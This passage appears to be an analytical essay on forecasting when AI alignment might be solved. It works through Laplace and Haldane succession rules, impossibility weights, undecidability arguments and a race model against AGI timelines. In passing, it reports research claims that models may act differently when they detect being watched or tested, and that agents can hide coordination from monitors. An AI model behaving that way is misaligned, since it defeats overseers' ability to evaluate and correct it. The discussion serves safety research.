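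Inventors had been designing wheels that were supposed to turn forever since at least the twelfth century. In the 1840s physicists established that energy is conserved, so no machine can keep doing work without a supply of energy. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which asked for a mechanical procedure that could tell whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. Only eight years later, in 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such procedure exists. At the end of 1935, Laplace's rule would have given a 56% chance that somebody would find one within ten years.

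Two of these problems have good substitutes. Archimedes squared the circle using a spiral, which a straightedge and compass can't draw, and with those two tools alone anyone can construct a square as close to the circle's area as they like. Computers settle many individual statements of logic, although no procedure settles all of them. Perpetual motion has no such substitute. So when somebody proves a problem impossible, we still have to ask whether people needed exactly that version.

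### The impossibility weight

A forecaster can allow for such cases by giving a starting weight w to the possibility that no solution exists. If none exists, n failures in a row are certain. If one does exist, they happen with probability S, the survival function after n trials. After n failures, the impossibility weight is therefore

w / (w + (1 − w)S).

The chance of a solution is the old forecast multiplied by whatever weight remains on the problem being solvable.

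Suppose someone in 2000 gave a 20% chance that alignment has no solution, and used a first-trial probability of 1/100 if it has one. If a solution exists, the chance of 26 failures is 99/125, or 79%, so those failures raise the probability that no solution exists from 20% to 24%. Allowing for that possibility lowers the chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 from 7.4% to 5.6%. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 26 failures if a solution exists is only 1/27, so the probability that no solution exists rises to 87% and the forecast falls from 27% to 3.5%.

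| First-trial probability | Impossibility weight after 26 failures (20% at the start) | Forecast for 2027 to 2036 with no impossibility weight | Forecast with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 87% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 1/10 | 49% | 22% | 11% |
| 1/20 | 37% | 18% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 24% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 21% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 20% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Laplace's rule now gives a lower forecast than a first-trial probability of 1/100 does. Raising the first-trial probability above about 1/15 lowers the forecast, because the 26 failures would be more surprising if a solution existed and so are stronger evidence that none does. With a 20% starting probability that the problem is unsolvable, the forecast can't exceed 12% at any first-trial probability, compared with 28% if the problem is assumed to be solvable.

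The failures barely distinguish an impossible problem from an extremely hard one. With a first-trial probability of 1/10,000, the chance of 26 failures is 99.7%, so moving the 20% from "impossible" to 1/10,000 would barely change the ten-year forecast, though it would matter for a forecast covering the next hundred thousand years.

### Jumps that look too large

Davidson did the same calculation for AGI, with 64 failures and the same initial 20% weight on impossibility. By 2020, that weight had risen to only 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 52% with 1/20 and 67% with 1/10. He found the large increases implausible, and counted them heavily against first-trial probabilities of 1/20 or more and slightly against those between 1/100 and 1/20.

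Our view of how strongly past failure suggests that a problem is unsolvable limits the first-trial probability we can assign. If someone in 1956 thought AGI was probably possible, and doesn't think that 64 years without it shows otherwise, they can't also have expected success within a decade or so. In the running example, with any first-trial probability above about 1/17, alignment's 26 years of failure at least double the 20% probability that it is unsolvable. Most people don't regard those years as such strong evidence, so they should accept a lower first-trial probability.

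For some problems, though, a large jump is reasonable. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Paul Christiano's remark that clean algorithmic problems are usually solvable within ten years or provably impossible. If the median wait for a solvable problem is ten years, 26 failures raise the probability that the problem is impossible from 20% to 47%. Christiano was arguing against pessimism about alignment. He said that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty, and that if the clean versions of alignment were impossible, the remaining work would be messier but would mostly consist of many fairly easy tasks.

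### Re-weighting several priors

Updating the impossibility weight is a special case of the method Davidson uses to combine versions of his forecast, which he calls updating a hyperprior (a prior over priors). The forecaster multiplies each version's starting weight by the probability of the failures so far under that version, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 100%. Under the version in which no solution exists, that probability is 100%.

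The table starts with 20% on impossibility and divides the rest equally among three first-trial probabilities.

| Version | Starting weight | Chance of 26 failures | Weight at the end of 2026 | Chance of a solution, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 27% | 42% | 15% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 27% | 79% | 27% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 27% | 92% | 32% | 3.0% |
| No solution exists | 20% | 100% | 26% | 0% |

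The combined forecast is 5.6%. It would have been 7.6% with the starting weights unchanged. Most of the drop comes from 1/20 losing weight.

Davidson warns against counting the failures twice. The starting weights should reflect how plausible each version looked before the work began. A forecaster shouldn't give 1/20 a lower starting weight because it implied an early success that didn't happen, since the calculation already lowers its weight for that. Re-weighting also makes the forecaster respond more strongly to failure overall, so anyone who chose the number of virtual successes to get a reasonable response should raise it slightly, by about 0.2 in Davidson's calculations.

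Re-weighting changed his AGI forecasts by less than one percentage point when all the first-trial probabilities lay between 1/1000 and 1/100. When he started with equal weights on 1/10 and 1/100, it lowered the forecast for 2036 from 13% to 10%.

### Haldane's rule

Laplace's rule has the same problem with general laws, such as "all ravens are black", because it makes them certain to fail eventually. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the first specific repair to the biologist Haldane in 1932. In the simplest case, as they describe it, he gives a probability of one half to the law having no exceptions and spreads the other half evenly over every possible proportion of exceptions, as Laplace did.

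After n confirming cases and no exceptions, the law has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the chance Laplace's rule gives that the next case will conform. The chance of an exception next time is the chance that the law is false, 1/(n + 2), multiplied by Laplace's chance of an exception, also 1/(n + 2), so it shrinks roughly as 1/n². *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a similar proposal by the statistician Jeffreys, who set aside some of the prior for the extreme cases in which all or none of a population has a property.

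For an unsolved problem, the law is "no trial will ever succeed", and the exception would be a solution. Haldane's rule then gives a 27/28, or 96%, probability that alignment is impossible, and a 1.0% chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036. This is far too pessimistic, because the Laplace half of the calculation assumes that a solvable problem is likely to be solved almost at once. If we keep Haldane's even odds on impossibility but use a first-trial probability of 1/100 for a solvable problem, the probability of impossibility rises only from 50% to 56%, and the chance of a solution in the same decade is 3.3%.

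Haldane's formula for other starting weights contained a mistake. With a weight of w on the law, the chance of an exception on the next trial is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)), but he printed 1 in place of 1 − w. Wagenmakers and colleagues noticed that his version gives a positive chance of an exception even for someone certain of the law. With w at 20% and 26 failures, it gives a 0.58% chance of a solution in 2027 instead of the correct 0.46%.

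Medical statisticians have a similar tool for data in which some cases never end. Their cure models split patients into those who will eventually relapse and those who never will. The survival function then levels off at the cured share instead of falling to zero:

S(t) = w + (1 − w)S₁(t),

where S₁ is the survival function for the others. For open problems, w is the impossibility weight, and putting this S(t) into the earlier formula, 1 − S(36)/S(26), gives the same 5.6%.

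Researchers who follow a large group of patients for long enough can see the survival curve flatten and estimate w from the data. A single unsolved problem gives no such curve. Even Bergal's list of conjectures would help little, because at its rate of 0.6% a year, the share still unsolved takes almost four centuries to fall to 10%, and few of the conjectures are that old. The 20% for alignment therefore has to come from arguments about alignment itself.

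### Certifying every system

Many impossibility arguments rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, such as always giving safe answers, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why no verifier can correctly judge whether every AI system is aligned. Suppose a verifier could read any system's code and report whether the system was aligned. A saboteur could then build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if it passes and behaving well if it fails. The verifier would be wrong about this system either way.

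The standard reply is that people don't need to certify every possible system. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave this reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which argued that a superintelligence can't be contained. The Centre's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems work correctly. A LessWrong post, *design implement and verify*, applies Rice's theorem to programs that add two numbers. A programmer can write one that adds correctly only if some other program runs forever, and there may be no way to find out whether that other program does, but it is still possible to write a program that adds.

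Melo and colleagues accept the reply and build on it. They propose starting with components that are proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Their simplest example attaches a judge to a model that always finishes its computation. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a safe dummy answer instead, so the system is aligned by construction, according to that judge.

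This shows that the theorem can't rule out an aligned system, but it does little to help anyone build one, because somebody still has to write a judge that recognises every harmful answer. A system that often returns a dummy answer may also be useless. The guarantee can also fail when developers run the model in a loop as an agent, because the agent may never reach a final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

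Other results concern how long checking takes. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that deciding whether a simple feedforward neural network is aligned on every possible input is NP-hard. This means that no known method is quick in every case. The paper also argues that a reliable check that is practical to run can't cover an unlimited range of inputs. But these results are about worst cases, and developers can choose networks that are easier to check.

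### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the standard reply fails for AGI. He agrees that somebody could verify one fixed system at one moment, but an AGI that improves itself will soon have changed. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general, from a system's present safety, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He also thinks a more capable AI supervisor wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI would be an AGI too, and would need auditing.

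He also rejects Melo and colleagues' suggestion that limiting systems to finite computations avoids the difficulty. A particular finite system can in principle be checked exhaustively, though possibly not in any reasonable time. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general method for certifying a property across all finite systems. He thinks a self-modifying AGI needs a guarantee that covers all of them, because nobody knows which system it will become.

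His conclusion depends on his definitions. He counts a system as general only if it keeps changing what it does, so by his definition any system whose behaviour is fixed enough to certify permanently is narrow. Most people would still call a system general if it could do any human job but changed only when its developers replaced it. Those developers could check each new version before using it, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats such proofs as a sacrifice of generality or speed. The sacrifice may be large, and competitors may refuse to make it, but his theorem doesn't rule it out.

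Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a real impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its goals stable and its total chance of failure low, or that nobody can direct those goals at the consequences its programmers want. That is a much stronger claim than that no general test exists.

### Safety that falls short of certainty

Engineers rarely demand certainty, so a result that rules out only perfect safety would matter little in practice. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to address this with a theorem that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety also holds when a small rate of error is allowed. This makes the results harder to dismiss, but it doesn't extend them to new kinds of problems. If the original result rules out a perfectly accurate test that works for every system, the extended one also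 rules out a slightly less accurate test for every system, and developers can still look for a particular system that is safe.

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies less on theorems. He acknowledges that worst-case results don't make every system hard to verify, and that people can solve narrow alignment problems. He argues against a general solution by pointing to gaps in each practical method. Training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want, models can behave differently when they detect signs of being watched, and agents can hide their coordination from monitors. He also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

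He also argues that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether such a system counts as aligned depends on how bad each failure is. A thousand rude answers a day would be tolerable, but a single failure that let an AI system seize control would not be. Großmann isn't satisfied with proposals to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to get a numerical guarantee, since the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

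Großmann adds that well-behaved systems can still cause harm together. In one experiment he describes, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He is arguing that solving alignment would not make society safe, so a forecaster who defines the solution as a method for individual systems shouldn't raise the impossibility weight because of it.

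### Control and safety together

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can have both control over AI and safety. He imagines a passenger telling a smart car to stop. The car might stop at once in the middle of the motorway, pull onto the shoulder, guess that the passenger wants a toilet and drive to the next rest stop, or ignore such commands and drive to a gym because exercise would be good for the passenger. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less control the passenger has, but people who keep full control can give foolish or malicious orders. He concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which he thinks inadequate when human survival is at stake.

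He makes a good case that complete control and complete safety can't be combined. But many people would accept the car that drives to the rest stop, and he doesn't prove his premise that partial safety is worthless against existential risks. One proof he quotes shows only that no method can stop every unsafe AI from existing, because someone could take a safe AI program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. A method for building safe AI could still exist.

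Containment is another separate target. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* agrees that trying to contain an increasingly intelligent AI will probably fail, and instead works on AI that would do good without containment.

Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check this before investing in a problem. That is a fair reason to give impossibility some weight. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky also points out that some human minds are nice and wish they were nicer. This suggests that a well-meaning mind is possible, though nobody designed those minds and none of them is a superintelligence.

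### Choosing the weight

The impossibility weight should depend on what counts as a solution. The starting weights in the table are only examples, and the first-trial probability is 1/100 throughout.

| What would count as a solution | Starting weight | Weight after 26 failures | Chance in 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that certifies any AI system | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Complete safety with people in complete control | 90% | 92% | 0.6% |
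| A lasting guarantee for a system that keeps rewriting itself | 50% | 56% | 3.3% |
| A method that makes the systems people build behave as intended, with few failures | 10% | 12% | 6.5% |

Only the 100% in the top row follows from a theorem. The other weights are judgments about how widely the theorems and the practical difficulties apply.

The number of impossibility papers is a poor guide to these weights. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, derives several of its results from Rice's theorem, so those results are applications of one argument. The underlying theorems, by Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot, are also old. A well-informed forecaster could already have allowed for them in the starting weight in 2000, and would have no reason to raise it each time somebody applied them to AI.

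## Will alignment be solved before AGI arrives?

The forecasts so far cover fixed periods, mostly 2027 to 2036. Many people instead want to know whether researchers will solve alignment before AGI arrives, and the date of AGI is uncertain too. A forecaster can treat this as a race between two waiting times, one until alignment is solved and one until AGI arrives.

### The chance that alignment comes first

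With one virtual success, a problem unsolved for n years has a median remaining wait of N − 1 + n years. If this median is b for alignment and c for AGI, the chance that alignment is still unsolved t years from now is b/(b + t), and the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is c/(c + t).

Alignment wins the race if researchers solve it at some time t and AGI hasn't arrived by then. The chance that they solve it in a short interval dt around t is b/(b + t)² × dt, which is the amount by which the survival function falls in that interval. If the two dates are independent, we can multiply this by c/(c + t) and add up the results over every t:

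∫ b/(b + t)² × c/(c + t) dt, from 0 to infinity.

Writing u for t/b and k for c/b turns this into

k ∫ 1/((1 + u)²(k + u)) du.

The fraction splits into two parts that are easier to integrate:

1/((k − 1)(1 + u)²) + [1/(k + u) − 1/(1 + u)]/(k − 1)².

From 0 to infinity, the left-hand part integrates to 1/(k − 1) and the right-hand part to −ln k/(k − 1)². The chance that alignment comes first is therefore

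k/(k − 1) − k ln k/(k − 1)².

The formula is undefined when k is 1, but its value approaches one half as k approaches 1, as it should when the two median waits are equal. The probability depends only on the ratio of the median waits. If AGI's median wait is a tenth of alignment's, alignment has a 17% chance of coming first, whether the median waits are 1 and 10 years or 100 and 1,000.

### An old prior for AGI and a recent forecast

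Davidson's calendar-year prior for AGI has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years, so the median remaining wait is 369 years. For alignment, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the median remaining wait is 125 years. The ratio of the two waits, k, is 2.95, which gives alignment a 67% chance of being solved before AGI arrives. This advantage comes almost entirely from assuming that alignment was the easier problem, since the chance falls to 52% with 1/300 for both.

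Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than 369 years from now. Metaculus (2020) asks them for the date of the first general AI system. The median answer was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 (according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki) and October 2032 in July 2026. The last of these dates is about six years after the end of 2026. The table also includes medians at the ends of 2028 and 2044, because the middle half of the October 2025 forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

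| Forecast for AGI | Median wait from the end of 2026 | Alignment first, first-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's calendar-year prior | 369 years | 86% | 67% | 52% |
| Median at the end of 2044 | 18 years | 43% | 21% | 12% |
| Median at the end of 2032 | 6 years | 27% | 11% | 6% |
| Median at the end of 2028 | 2 years | 14% | 5% | 3% |

Using the formula with a Metaculus median assumes that the Metaculus forecast has the same shape as an elapsed-time prior, which is roughly true. In October 2025 the median was 7.6 years away. An elapsed-time prior with that median puts the middle half of its probability between 2.5 and 23 years away, compared with about 3 to 20 years for the Metaculus forecast.

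The shape of the AGI forecast affects alignment's chance of coming first. If AGI were certain to arrive exactly six years after the end of 2026, alignment at 1/100 would have only a 4.6% chance of being solved first. The 11% in the table is higher because AGI might take much longer than six years. More than two-fifths of that 11% comes from cases in which researchers solve alignment after 2046 but before AGI arrives. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will come by the 2040s should use a lower figure.

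Two adjustments from earlier sections change the 11% estimate. Counting research effort instead of years, with the field growing by 20% a year, raises it to 19%. Starting with a 20% probability that alignment is impossible lowers the 11% to about 8%.

### Why direct evidence now dominates the AGI forecast

Davidson's isolated observer, who knows only the research inputs and that AGI hasn't been built, would give a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 when counting calendar years from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson's central estimate in 2021, which also counted researchers and computing power, was 8% by the end of 2036. The Metaculus median of October 2032 implies more than 50% by then, and about 62% if the forecast has the shape described above. Davidson also requires AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work, but this can't explain most of the difference.

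The difference comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. Raising 8% to 62% multiplies the odds by about 19, so the forecasters are treating the AI progress they have seen as about 19 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Davidson's calendar-year prior gave 1.9% by the end of that year.

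The forecasts can also move in different directions. Under an elapsed-time prior with one virtual success, each year without AGI makes the median wait a year longer, so it can only move the median date later, by two years each time. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written in spring 2022, reports that the site's median date for AGI moved earlier, from 2043 to 2037, while the author was writing, perhaps because of a run of impressive results.

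None of this refutes Davidson's 8%, which he offered only as a starting point. But a forecaster who uses his 369-year wait for AGI today to estimate whether alignment will be solved first is ignoring most of what people know about AI.

### Should alignment get the same correction?

It seems unfair to update AGI on direct evidence and leave alignment with a prior from 2000. Multiplying alignment's odds by the same factor of 19 would raise the chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 from 7.4% to 60%. The median wait for a solution would fall to about six and a half years, and alignment and AGI would be almost equally likely to come first.

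There is direct evidence of progress on alignment. Anthropic's audits found much less misbehaviour in its models during 2025, and AI agents have reduced several kinds of bad behaviour in experiments. Transformer calls some researchers' new optimism remarkable, given how alignment looked to many people in the 2010s.

But if Hubinger and Leike are right that today's models are the easy case, these results would be quite likely even if aligning a superintelligence were very hard, so they should change the forecast only a little. Success on a capability test shows that a system can do the job, but good behaviour on an alignment test is weaker evidence because the system may have recognised that it was being tested.

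A forecaster might therefore multiply alignment's odds by 3 instead of 19. The 3 is a guess, but a much higher number is hard to defend when nobody has tried the methods on a system more capable than its overseers. A factor of 3 raises the ten-year forecast from 7.4% to 19%, and the chance that alignment is solved before AGI from 11% to 21%. If the target is only a model that passes today's tests, the evidence is far more direct, and a factor of 19 could be too low.

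### Tools that speed up both

The formula assumes that the two dates are independent, which is false because alignment researchers and AI developers use the same computers and models and many of the same methods.

This kind of dependence doesn't change alignment's chance of coming first, as long as both kinds of research speed up equally. Suppose better tools double the speed of all AI research, including alignment. Both median waits halve, k stays the same, and alignment's chance of coming first stays at 11%. If nobody can predict how large the speed-up will be, the two dates become strongly correlated, but the speed-up still doesn't change which comes first.

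A tool changes the odds if it helps alignment research more than AGI development, or the reverse. The table gives the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives if alignment research speeds up from 2027 while the median wait for AGI stays at six years.

| Speed of alignment research | Alignment first, first-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11% |
| 2 times faster | 17% |
| 5 times faster | 28% |
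| 21 times faster | 50% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an even race would require research to go 54 times faster.

Whether AI agents will help alignment research more than other AI research is an open question. The two kinds of work are technically similar, so agents will probably become able to do both at about the same time. Alignment could still benefit more, because a company with a lead could put most of its agents on it, and some capabilities research may need so much computing power that extra agents can't speed it up as much. But alignment results are harder to check, which favors capabilities research, because agents work fastest when a score tells them whether they have succeeded.

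Solving alignment could also affect when AGI arrives. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus AGI question, one of the factors suggested by users is that somebody solves alignment. The user who added it hoped that timelines would be "longer without this & shorter with it". If developers do wait for a solution, AGI can't arrive first, and the formula that treats the two dates as independent underestimates the chance that alignment is solved in time.

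### Alignment work that needs advanced systems

Researchers may be unable to do the most important work until very capable systems exist. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risk microdynamics survey* argues that people are unlikely to solve alignment independently of AGI, because the work goes dramatically faster when they can experiment on AI systems and try more than once. The commenter was discussing a test for misalignment, which they expected people to develop within days of deploying an aligned superintelligence.

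On this view the relevant deadline is superintelligence, and the useful trials all happen between the arrival of AGI and that deadline. If this window lasts w years, and each year in it is worth x ordinary years of research, the chance of a solution is

wx/(N − 1 + wx).

The length of the window is uncertain. According to the Metaculus essay, forecasters in April 2022 expected about six months between AGI and a system at least as good as the best human at any task. They gave a 25% chance that it would take less than seven weeks and a 75% chance of less than 27 months. A related question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, had an estimate of 32.6 months in October 2025. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, using 32.6 months instead of six makes a large difference to the estimated chance of solving alignment within the window.

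| Time between AGI and superintelligence | Ordinary research speed | 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% | 9% |
| 32.6 months | 2.7% | 35% |

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is a reason to expect a short gap. His reasons to expect a longer one include shortages of computing power and the difficulty of finding training data that would take a system beyond human ability. He adds that AI skills are uneven, so a system might beat experts in some ways and fail absurdly in others. A long gap would give alignment researchers time to work with systems that are useful but not yet overwhelming.

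The formula for the window doesn't include the date of AGI. If the crucial experiments need AGI, waiting another twenty years for it adds almost nothing to the chance of solving alignment, while an extra year between AGI and superintelligence adds a lot. The 35% also assumes that researchers can fail many times during the window. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mistakes that matter to be lethal, which would leave researchers with far fewer useful trials.

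### Pauses

A pause helps alignment if alignment research can continue while AGI development stops. Suppose governments prevented AGI for ten years from the start of 2027, and the median wait for AGI after the pause was again six years. The chance that alignment comes first would rise from 27% to 44% under Laplace's rule, from 11% to 17% at 1/100, and from 6% to 8% at 1/300. The people most pessimistic about alignment often want a pause most, but by this arithmetic a ten-year pause would raise their estimate the least, and they would need a much longer one to get the same increase.

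At 1/100, doubling the speed of alignment research also gives 17%, so it would help about as much as the ten-year pause. Whether more funding could double the speed depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the cost of the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in today's money, and argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding. If alignment instead requires an idea that nobody has had yet, it may be easier to gain time than to speed up research.

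Developers might also hold AGI back until they think it is safe. A forecaster who gives this a 20% chance, and assumes that they would wait as long as necessary and judge correctly, should raise the 11% to 29% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11). Most of that 29% would then come from a belief about companies and governments. OpenAI abandoned the release of one misaligned model in 2026, but withholding a product for a few months is much easier than withholding AGI for decades.

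### How much does extra time help?

People who debate AI risk on online forums disagree about how much the date of AGI matters for alignment. Some argue that the difference between 10 years and 100 is unimportant, because people either notice a problem quickly or never notice it. One of their examples is a portable air conditioner that cools one room while drawing hot air into the rest of the house. An owner who doesn't know to look for this won't notice it within six months and is unlikely to notice it in the next fifty years.

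The reply is that fifty years give people many more chances to notice a problem. Visitors complain that the rooms are hot, and eventually someone suspects the air conditioner. The Romans didn't know how malaria spreads, but they worked out that it had something to do with bad air. Alignment researchers also differ from the average air conditioner owner, so what most people fail to notice is a poor guide to what those researchers will miss.

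The examples reflect a disagreement about the prior. Both sides accept that some problems are too hard for anyone to solve in any relevant period, but they differ on how likely a problem is to fall between those and the ones solved quickly. The table shows three possibilities for alignment, all judged at the end of 2026.

| Further years available | First-trial probability 1/100, one virtual success | Total time needed spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 to 1,000,000 years | 10% chance that it is easy (20% a year), otherwise never solved |
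|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 44% | 15% | 10% |

In the middle column, the forecaster has no idea whether alignment needs ten years or a hundred thousand, and gives each tenfold range the same prior probability. Each doubling of the total time spent on the problem then adds 6.6 percentage points to the chance of success, so the 26 years to 2052 add as much as the 52 years after that. Having 100 more years instead of 10 makes success almost five times as likely, but still leaves an 85% chance of failure.

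The last column matches the claim that time hardly matters, but it is hard to reconcile with 26 years without a solution. If alignment were easy enough to have a 20% chance of being solved each year, the chance of it staying unsolved for 26 years would be only 0.3%. A forecaster who still thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is this easy must have put that chance at about 97% in 2000. Someone who holds this view needs another reason to discount those years, such as believing that useful work became possible only recently.

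Another argument on the same side is that developers need perhaps 18 months to implement, test and deploy their best current idea, so more time would matter only if AGI might arrive within about that period. This assumes that more years won't bring better ideas, which is the point in dispute. The delay only slightly lowers the chance of solving alignment before AGI. If researchers must find a solution 18 months before AGI, the chance falls from 11% to 10% at 1/100, and from 27% to 24% under Laplace's rule. The delay matters more for a forecaster with a much shorter median for AGI, who could reasonably pay engineers to shorten it.

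### Forecasting questions on the race

The closest forecast to this section's question is Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, on whether someone will solve the control problem before the creation of "weak" AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as restricting what an AI can do. According to the Metaculus essay, the question resolves as No even if somebody solves the problem after AGI but before superintelligence. The forecast was 10% in April 2022 and has since fallen to 1%. That is the median of 212 forecasters, and the mean is 4.5%.

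Weak AGI should arrive sooner than the system in the October 2032 forecast. If its median is two years away, the formula gives 5% with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 1% with 1/1000. The median forecaster's answer therefore matches a very pessimistic elapsed-time prior, with a median wait for alignment of about a thousand years. A simpler explanation is that forecasters doubt anyone could convince the world of a solution within a few years, however hard they think the problem is. The question also counts only solutions that come before the deadline, so people who expect a solution a year after AGI would give the same answer as people who expect none.

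Other forecasting questions cover parts of the issue. NMorrison's question on whether OpenAI will announce a solution by 30 June 2027 was still at 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) estimated that 30.6% of the experts would call 2029's techniques sufficient. By June 2026 their estimate had fallen to 19.8%. This fall is weak evidence against giving alignment a large correction for recent progress, since the forecasters became more pessimistic after seeing a year of improving models.

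On the play-money betting site Manifold, the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* lists possible reasons for a good outcome. One, which stood at 5% in March 2026, is that people make a huge effort to hold AI back and solve alignment in the extra time. This figure assumes the outcome is good, so the overall chance that people delay AI and solve alignment first would be lower.

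Another Manifold market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, uses a later deadline. It resolves one year after Metaculus's question on the date of AGI does, or as N/A if no AGI meeting the Metaculus criteria exists by 2050. The question is whether leading AI researchers and leading AIs say they have agreed on a clear plan that will keep any further development safe. The market's creator plans to decide mainly by asking three leading AIs, using a prompt that sets the threshold at 90% of leading AI developers.

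That market stood at 35%, far above the 1% on Metaculus. Some of the gap could reflect a belief that AGI will help researchers solve alignment soon after it arrives. But an agreed plan is also a lower standard than a solution, the judges would include the systems whose safety is in question, and traders have bet very little money on the market. Traders who expect AGI to kill everyone also have little reason to push the price down, because they could not collect their winnings.
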